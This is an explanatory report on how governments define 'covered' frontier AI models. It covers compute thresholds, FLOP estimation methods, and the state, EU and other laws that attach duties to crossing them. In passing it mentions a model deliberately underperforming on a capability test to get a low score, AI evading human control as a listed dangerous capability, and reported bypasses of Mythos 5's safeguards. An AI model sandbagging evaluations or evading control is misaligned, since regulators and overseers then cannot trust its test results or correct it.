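# Defining a "Covered Frontier Model": How Governments Decide Which AI Models Get Special Treatment

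## What a covered-model definition does

A small number of companies build general-purpose AI models that can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. The most capable of these models are called frontier models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws about them, and US Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, concerns the ones with advanced hacking ability. Every such rule needs a definition that lets someone tell which models it applies to, and those are called covered models.

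A covered-model definition is awkward to write because lawmakers worry about what a model might do, but the facts they can most easily put in a statute are about how its developer built it. Those facts are only a rough guide to what the model might do.

### Training, and why dangers surface late

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also fine-tune models by training them further on a smaller, chosen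 set of examples. Engineers count the arithmetic used in all this training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and call the total the model's training compute.

Nobody programs the skills a model gains in training by hand, so nobody has a list of them. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as they add compute, but particular skills are harder to forecast. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) pointed to modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, all of which seemed to arrive abruptly as models grew. Some researchers had argued that these jumps are an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that improvement looks gradual when answers can earn partial credit. The paper replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with whether a driverless car crashes, and that nobody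 knows beforehand which kind of partial credit would give the right forecast.

Testing the finished model helps, but testers cannot cover every possible task, and users keep making models better after release by connecting them to search engines, fine-tuning them on their own data or finding better ways to ask. A test result therefore describes the model only as the testers used it at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers released new models with extra safeguards because, even with the finished models available to test, they could not confidently rule out that the models would help a novice develop weapons.

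### The five parts

A definition has to settle which quantity to measure, what to measure it on, the threshold at which the rule applies, who decides, and what happens next.

For the first two, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor, describe a threshold as a simple decision rule. It compares a quantity with a value, and anyone above the value gets more scrutiny. Other fields are full of them. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision, and children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead. For AI the report sorts the candidate quantities into four groups:

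- facts about the developer, such as headcount or revenue
- the cost of building the model, in money or compute
- facts about the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws
- its impact, such as the number of business users

The advice is for lawmakers to start from the rule's purpose. Company size is a sensible measure if they want to spare start-ups. To stop the misuse of a dangerous skill, they should test models for that skill.

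This advice is hard to follow when the relevant figure isn't available in time. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can get test scores only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A duty to keep the training run secure therefore cannot depend on a figure that is available only after training. Training compute is also much harder for outsiders to check than test scores, because they can rerun a test but need some view of the developer's computers to verify compute.

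A definition can measure a single model, a family of related models or a company. Families are difficult because it can be unclear whether related models should count as one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as essentially the company's more restricted Mythos 5 with safety guardrails added. A rule about underlying ability would treat the two as one model, but a rule about what the public can get out of a product might not.

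A fixed numerical threshold can work without an official deciding which models are covered. The developer does the counting, and coverage follows automatically. This is quick and inexpensive, but it leaves the regulated company to judge its own case. Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on an earlier AI rule in New York, that few companies may comply under such an arrangement. The alternative is designation, in which an official decides that a particular model is covered.

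Three American rules combine the parts in different ways. They are California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), a federal export rule of January 2025 (summarised in Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*), and Executive Order 14409 (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

| | SB 53 | Export rule | Executive Order 14409 |
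|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Training compute; developer's revenue | Training compute | Advanced cyber capability |
| Threshold | Above 10^26 operations; above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Above 10^26 operations | Set through a classified process |
| Thing measured | A model, then a company with its affiliates | The unpublished weights of a model | A model |
| Decision-maker | None; coverage is automatic | None; coverage is automatic | Director of the National Security Agency |
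| Consequence | Published documents and reports | A licence for export to any country | Voluntary government access; early access for chosen partners |

SB 53 and the export rule both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but with different consequences. A company that crosses it in California must publish and report, while the export rule required companies to ask permission before sending the weights anywhere abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Trump administration chose not to enforce the export rule. A threshold that seems too low for a licence may be reasonable for a disclosure duty, so it makes little sense to argue about the number before deciding what crossing it should require.

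### Burdens and privileges

Governments have attached at least seven kinds of special treatment to covered models or their developers.

- SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Developers in California must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
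- From January 2028 Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, with rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
- Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
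- California also imposes a security duty, since a large developer's framework has to cover how it protects unreleased weights from tampering and theft.
- An export licence requirement, such as the one the Bureau of Industry and Security created for the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025, forces a developer to get permission before sending a model abroad.
- Under the executive order, developers and the government can together choose organisations to receive a powerful model early, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

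Most of these are burdens on the developer, but early access is a privilege that goes mainly to users. Under the White House order, agencies should ease access to such tools for groups including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A developer that expects only paperwork therefore has a reason to stay just below the threshold, while a bank that hopes to repair its systems before attackers get the same tool would want the model designated early.

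The same model can bring both restrictions and privileged access. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Officials had received reports that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models' hacking skills. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" for Mythos 5 alone, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. For a few days, those organisations had a tool that Anthropic's other customers had lost. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

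In this case, Commerce named two models in a letter to one company without using any threshold. Mayer Brown call the legal grounds novel, and a customer with staff in Canada promptly challenged them in court. Mayer Brown suggest that the department could later publish the technical parameters that concern it, so that other developers would know whether their models might be affected. The practical case for a definition is that developers can plan around a published threshold in a way they can't with a letter. Keeping the definition secret weakens that benefit. The government finished its voluntary framework under the executive order in August 2026 but had not published it a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of covered models among the unknowns.

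### Covering too many models, or too few

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that the purpose calls for. A threshold of 10^26 training operations can be both. It is over-inclusive if a company uses twice that many operations to train a general-purpose model that turns out mediocre and can do no harm that free models couldn't already do. It is under-inclusive if another company trains a small model on the outputs of a much stronger one, a method known as distillation, and the small model gains the stronger one's skill at breaking into computers. The threshold misses the small model because its own training used a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

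In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that an overly broad definition burdens developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. She adds that rules meant for exceptional models become less targeted as they cover more models.

Whether an omission counts as an error depends on what the rule is for. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for the most toxic molecules. They deliberately exclude such systems from their definition of frontier AI because the systems do only one thing and their makers can foresee the harm. They thought a targeted law would handle these systems better. The same omission would be a serious gap in a statute against AI-designed poisons.

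Legal scholars also want a definition to be clear, easy to apply without expert knowledge, and able to accommodate technical change. These goals conflict. A single number is easy to apply but adapts poorly to change, while a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" adapts well but is hard to apply.

### A relative word and fixed numbers

"Frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. If one developer releases a model in January and a rival releases a better one in March, the January model stays on the frontier until the following March, when the rival model has been in wide use for a year. It then drops off, although nothing about it has changed. EU law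 also includes a relative test, based on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Yet the main thresholds are fixed, at 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. The advantage is that a company planning a training run can work out whether it will cross 10^26, whereas it can't know what its competitors will have released by the time it finishes. The drawback is that a fixed threshold doesn't adjust as the technology changes.

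A less-discussed defect of a relative test is that it can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. A model that can guide a novice towards a biological weapon doesn't lose that ability when ten better models appear. It may become less dangerous if society's defences improve, but that doesn't depend on its rank. California's legislature recognised this problem in the findings at the start of SB 53, where it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

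The regulatory use of "frontier" goes back to a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They applied "frontier AI" to highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and a rule that applies only after proof of danger would then come too late. Models can also spread quickly. Users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMa online within a week of its restricted release in February 2023. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted the rules to cover development too. They proposed tools including disclosure, whistleblower protection and audits, with licences reserved for the riskiest work.

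The paper acknowledged that a definition based on danger requires someone to judge how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the rules on judging its danger apply. Some of its authors preferred to define the frontier by novelty, for instance as any model trained with more compute than those already in use. The paper called the category dynamic and conceded that its definition was too imprecise for law. It suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations as one simple way to identify models that might be dangerous, or to exempt everything smaller.

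Parts of the 2023 paper are now out of date. It stated that no general-purpose model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. By April 2026 Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for public release, and the model had reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The term "frontier model" has lasted better, though its meaning changed when it entered law. The paper made danger central to the term, whereas SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, danger is one of the things a covered developer has to assess once the definition applies.

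## Counting training compute: the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

Most laws that single out frontier models do so by training compute. Engineers estimate it either from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The guidelines explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

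### Estimating from model size and data

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each weight in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the model forward costs about two operations per weight. Training adds a backward pass, in which an algorithm works out how to adjust each weight, and this costs about four more. That makes six operations per weight per token:

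C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens.

A hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. About 4% more data would take it over. It would have passed the EU's 10^25 threshold roughly a tenth of the way through training.

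The formula counts only active weights because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If the invented model had 2 trillion weights but used 400 billion for each token, putting the larger number into the formula would give a figure five times too high. The Commission gives the formula only for large "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which is negligible in a large enough model.

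Two of the Commission's examples show why regulators prefer compute to parameter count. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model, about a sixth of the size at 600 million parameters, took nearly twice as much compute (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

### Estimating from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that peak the chips achieve, and the running time in seconds. Chips never sustain their peak speed in a big training run because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

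As a second illustration, suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 60 days. Each has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, close to the 989 trillion that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, and they average 40% of it. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the total is

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

This run is just over the American threshold of 10^26. At 38% utilisation, it would total 9.85 × 10^25, just under it. A developer planning such a run would not know in advance whether it would cross the threshold, because utilisation depends on how often machines break down and how well the software keeps them busy.

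An estimate can also be wrong because it uses the wrong peak speed. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and an H100's peak roughly doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so an engineer has to use the peak for the precision used in the run. Training software also often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. The Commission doesn't require developers to count the repeated calculations, so a figure taken straight from chip usage can be too high.

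The Commission asks for an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, with a record of the method and assumptions. If a developer reports 9.6 × 10^25 operations, that margin allows a true value from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. California's statute sets no margin and prescribes no method. The margin and method matter a lot to a company whose largest model is within about a third of a threshold, but not to one whose largest model used 10^24 or 10^27 operations.

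### Which computing counts

The formula fits pretraining well, and pretraining once accounted for nearly all training compute. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. In both, a model generates text, which takes two operations per weight per token, before any weights are updated.

The EU has the most detailed rule on what counts as training compute. A recital of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at its start, includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the cumulative total. The Commission more generally tells developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the 90 rejects to find the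 ten. A developer that builds a model by merging the weights of existing models must also count the compute used to train them.

The Commission also lists work that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can download
- testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- exploratory research and failed experiments that taught the staff something but left nothing in the model
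- training a helper model, such as one that grades answers during reinforcement learning
- training the larger "parent" model in distillation, an omission with consequences for smaller copies of powerful models

The Commission counts compute more narrowly for its separate and much lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. It includes only compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights.

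*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers this much more briefly. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one). The list explicitly includes reinforcement learning, which might otherwise have been disputed, but not synthetic data.

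The omission could decide whether California's law covers the invented model at 9.6 × 10^25. Suppose its developer also had a model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens and kept one trillion of them, already included in the 40 trillion. Writing the text took 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 8 × 10^24, operations. If all of those operations count, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. If only the operations for the kept text count, or none do, the model stays under the threshold. A lawyer could argue either way from the words "original training run".

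### The American order of 2023

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy through the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that President Biden signed in October of that year. The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts with biological and other weapons, powerful automated hacking, and evading human control.

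The order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. Until it did, companies would have to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations kept developers from avoiding the threshold simply by doing part of the arithmetic in whole numbers.

Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. Bommasani and colleagues note, as one weakness of using compute as a measure, that models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of it. A threshold set for chatbots would therefore miss biological models. The state laws that followed have no separate threshold for these models. They cover only models that developers train on broad data and design for general output, which excludes a specialist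 protein model no matter how much compute it used.

Companies that were developing these models, or showed an intent to do so, had to report to the government on an ongoing basis. The reports covered current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. The legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that gives presidents power over industry for national defence.

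Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Running at 40% of capacity, a cluster of that size would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for malicious hacking. These provisions would have allowed the government to learn about big training runs from people other than the developer.

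President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The 10^26 figure survived in state law.

### The states

California, New York and Illinois all apply their laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. New York's RAISE Act at first also included a training-cost condition and expressly covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, the Center for Data Innovation reports. Illinois followed the same approach in SB 315. The signed act counts compute from the original training run together with compute from material modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives also uses 10^26.

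In all three states, the heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue, but compute alone determines who is a "frontier developer". In California, that includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, even if they have not crossed it yet.

Yet California doesn't require the company to tell anyone that it has started training, or that it has crossed 10^26. The first public sign may be the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases the model. The state's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives reports of incidents and, from large developers, a summary every three months of the risks of using their models internally. If a company miscounts and believes it is under the threshold, the state has no routine way to find out.

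Illinois is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text passed by the first chamber, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of having grounds to reasonably believe it has occurred. New York also has a 72-hour limit and, unlike California, a register of large developers, which opened ahead of the law's January 1, 2027 start date, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The register lists companies, so the state still can't use it to identify which models exceed the threshold.

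### The European Union

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has a different legal role. The AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, these include models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have such capabilities, but its developer may contest that presumption.

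Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must first notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining begins and to notify then if the estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, they must keep tracking the total during training and after release. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the developer reached it.

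A developer that disagrees with the presumption can send its arguments with the notice. It bears the burden of proving, with actual or forecast test results, that its model lacks the capabilities of the leading models. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because it thinks a model with good safeguards still has the underlying risk and the developer should keep managing it. If the Commission agrees that the model is not among the most advanced, the special duties end on the day the developer hears of the decision.

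The Commission may also designate a model above the threshold that its developer did not report, and fine the developer. It can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. California has no such power, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside SB 53 however dangerous it is.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

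The Commission uses a much lower threshold for general-purpose models, whose providers have duties mostly related to documentation and copyright. It treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations and produces text.

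### South Korea, Britain, China and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold set by government decree, currently 10^26. Their operators must identify and reduce risks over the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry.

Britain had not passed a statute on frontier models by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China and contain no compute figure. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 also contains no compute figure.

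| Rule | Threshold | Computing that counts | Who tells whom, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Computing used to train the model, with no list of stages | Developer to the Commerce Department, continuously, including planned training |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | No notice of crossing; incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
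| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | As in California | Large developers register; incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | As in California | No notice of crossing; incidents to the emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, as a presumption | All compute that contributes to capability, including private synthetic data | Developer to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will |
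| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | Operator submits results of its safety measures to the science ministry |

The developers of both invented training runs would have to notify the European Commission, probably before training began, if they meant to sell the models in the EU. California's law would cover the second model but not the first, though their training compute differs by 8%.

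### The case for compute

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that compute is an adequate way to pick out the models worth examining, and that the alternatives are worse. Nobody defends a particular number as the exact point at which models become dangerous.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made this argument at length in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). In their view, compute is currently the best measure for a first filter because it goes up with capability, developers can quantify it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They think crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer study, and that the study, not the threshold, should determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

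Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) take much the same position in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response by staff of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, to a draft of the report by Bommasani and colleagues. In the part on definitions, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo judge a measure by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly companies can tell whether the rules apply to them, and how well it adapts. They think compute does well on the first three and badly on the last.

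On risk, Arnold and Bernardo accept that a test of a model's abilities is closer to what lawmakers care about. But such tests are harder to define and carry out, and in April 2025 the models trained with the most compute were generally the most capable. They were also the most likely to spread into new uses and to show unexpected abilities. Developers can now also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which uses compute that no training threshold counts. Arnold and Bernardo argue that training compute is still linked to ability, because for any given amount of reasoning time, the model with more training compute tends to do better.

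Compute thresholds are also hard to evade. A company can restructure to stay below a revenue threshold, or have its model deliberately underperform on a test to get a low score, but to stay below a compute threshold it has to train with less compute, which usually makes the model less capable. Distillation is the main exception, and Arnold and Bernardo recognise it as a real obstacle.

They are right that most companies know which side of the threshold they are on, because compute varies by orders of magnitude. But this may not hold for the leading developers, which train models near the threshold. For them, a dispute over discarded synthetic data could decide whether a law applies.

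The timing argument is stronger. The EU's notice before training could not depend on a test score, because there would be no model to test yet. Bommasani and colleagues point out that knowing early also gives a company time to prepare.

Small developers benefit from a compute threshold because they don't have to do anything. The training run in the second illustration used 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, before salaries or failed experiments. A university group or start-up with a few hundred chips is so far below the threshold that it doesn't need an exemption or a lawyer. Arnold and Bernardo prefer a compute threshold to one based on the developer for now. Bommasani and colleagues support this preference with the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a highly influential model. A rule based on headcount could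 miss a developer like that and catch a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI.

Outside verification is currently the weakest of the advantages. A data centre operator can see roughly how many chips a customer used and for how long, which is most of the information the hardware method requires. That helps only if someone requires the operator to report, or if the operator isn't the developer. The 2023 order would have led to such reports. The state laws contain nothing comparable, and the EU relies first on the developer's best judgement, although the Commission can demand information.

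Bommasani and colleagues list the same strengths as Arnold and Bernardo but are less enthusiastic. They conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model and because the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. They recommend that lawmakers who do use compute treat it as a first screen that is easy to apply. The two groups disagree mostly about emphasis, and the practical question is whether a given law uses the number as a screen.

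The EU comes closest to using the threshold as a screen, because a developer can contest its model's classification and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In the three states, crossing 10^26 is enough for a model to be covered. Covering a model unnecessarily does little harm there when the main consequence is publishing documents. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because a model below the threshold never gets the closer review that should follow a screen.

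### Where the numbers came from

The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for these thresholds, and their history supports that view. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 in July 2023 as one simple possibility. Three months later the White House adopted it as a stopgap until the Commerce Department worked out something better. No model on the market had used that much compute until Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025, a month after the White House order was revoked. California put the figure into statute that September, and the other states copied it. The stopgap became the standard definition of a frontier model, though no one had shown that risk changes at or near 10^26.

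Setting the threshold above every existing model still has a rough logic. It imposes no requirements at first and covers only the next generation of models, which suits a government worried about abilities that haven't appeared yet.

The EU's negotiators set a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, also in 2023. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the leading model of that year, so the threshold covered GPT-4 and excluded nearly every other model. The Act's justification is little more than a statement that cumulative compute is a relevant measure of high-impact capability. By April 2026, experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

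Only the 10^23 threshold has published calculations behind it. The Act's recitals suggest that a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of about that size. The estimates varied nearly ninefold, from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, and the Commission chose a round number near the bottom of that range. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation, when its examples included several models below 10^23. It dropped those models, which academic groups and research non-profits had built, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the law was meant to cover.

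## How a fixed compute line goes out of date

A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations goes out of date in two ways. Developers learn to get more ability from each operation, so a model below the threshold can eventually do what once took a model above it, which makes the rule under-inclusive. Developers also acquire more chips and money, so more of them can afford a run of that size, which can make the rule over-inclusive. Both can happen in the same year.

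### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises when engineers improve a model's design, choose better training data or find better ways to adjust the weights. If last year's methods need six times as much compute as this year's to reach the same capability, efficiency has risen sixfold.

Six is roughly the annual figure that Ho and colleagues reached in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They placed models that had taken different tests on one scale of ability, which let them compare how much compute models of different dates needed for a given score. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the compute needed after t years to match a model that once took 10^26 operations is

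C(t) = 10^26 / g^t

Estimates of g vary. Work published in 2024 by some of the same researchers implied a rate of about threefold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains inside AI companies.

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
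| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

At the sixfold rate, an ability that first appears just above California's threshold would be available below the EU's 15 months later. In 2024 the think tank CNAS projected a slower change. It expected the cost of training a model to a given level to fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, even with cheaper hardware included.

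A single compute threshold can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. In a hypothetical case, one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, using methods that are two years out of date. A second company uses current methods and 5 × 10^25 operations. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, the first company would need 36 times as many operations, or 1.8 × 10^27, to match the second company's run. The second company should therefore get a much better model, but a threshold of 10^26 operations covers only the first company's.

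### Whether the gains depend on scale

The table is based on the assumption that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested that assumption. Earlier work had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed, and these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding innovations that other researchers had measured brought the total to under 100-fold.

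Comparing designs at increasing sizes revealed much of the missing gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperformed an older design called the LSTM by a wider margin as compute grew. People training small models had therefore gained far less than the headline figure from a decade of research.

Davidson uses made-up numbers to show how this affects measurement. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, efficiency seems to have risen a little over threefold. The company could instead use its 2026 methods in a run of the old size, 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain is only 2.5-fold. Davidson is interested in whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock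 of chips, and thinks the correction is small when companies measure progress every few months.

The correction could be larger for a legal threshold, which goes out of date when people match old results with *smaller* runs. If the gains are smaller in smaller runs, the table overstates how quickly developers with little compute can reach a given level of ability. The one-year figures are more reliable because the leading companies have plenty of experience with runs between 10^25 and 10^26. The two-year figures for the faster rates hold only if the newest methods work equally well at a small fraction of the scale.

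The estimate also depends on the starting model. If a developer reaches some level by using a great deal of compute with mediocre methods, the next company to reach it will look extremely efficient, even if its methods are ordinary. A researcher measuring how fast the best methods improve might leave such wasteful models out, but a regulator has more reason to include them, because the threshold applies to wasteful and efficient developers alike.

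### Ability gained after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can make one model much more useful than another even when both predicted text about equally well at the end of pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The three models had almost the same prediction error after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

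California and the EU both count the operations spent on reinforcement learning, but their thresholds treat these the same as pretraining operations, even though they may add more ability per operation. The Sonnet scores don't show how much compute the improvement took, because they come without compute figures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer at roughly the same time, which suggests but doesn't prove that the shift caused the faster progress.

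Reasoning models also use more compute after training, because they write long chains of intermediate steps, try several approaches and check their work. A model with 400 billion active weights, at two operations per weight, uses 8 × 10^11 operations for every token it writes. A 500-token answer without reasoning takes 4 × 10^14 operations. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the same question takes about a hundred times as many.

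Suppose a determined user runs 1,000 copies of this model to look for flaws in a piece of software, and each copy writes 100 million tokens. The search uses 8 × 10^22 operations, about as much as it took to train the European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters. That is less than a thousandth of what it would take to train the model the user is running, yet the search may produce results that no single answer would have contained.

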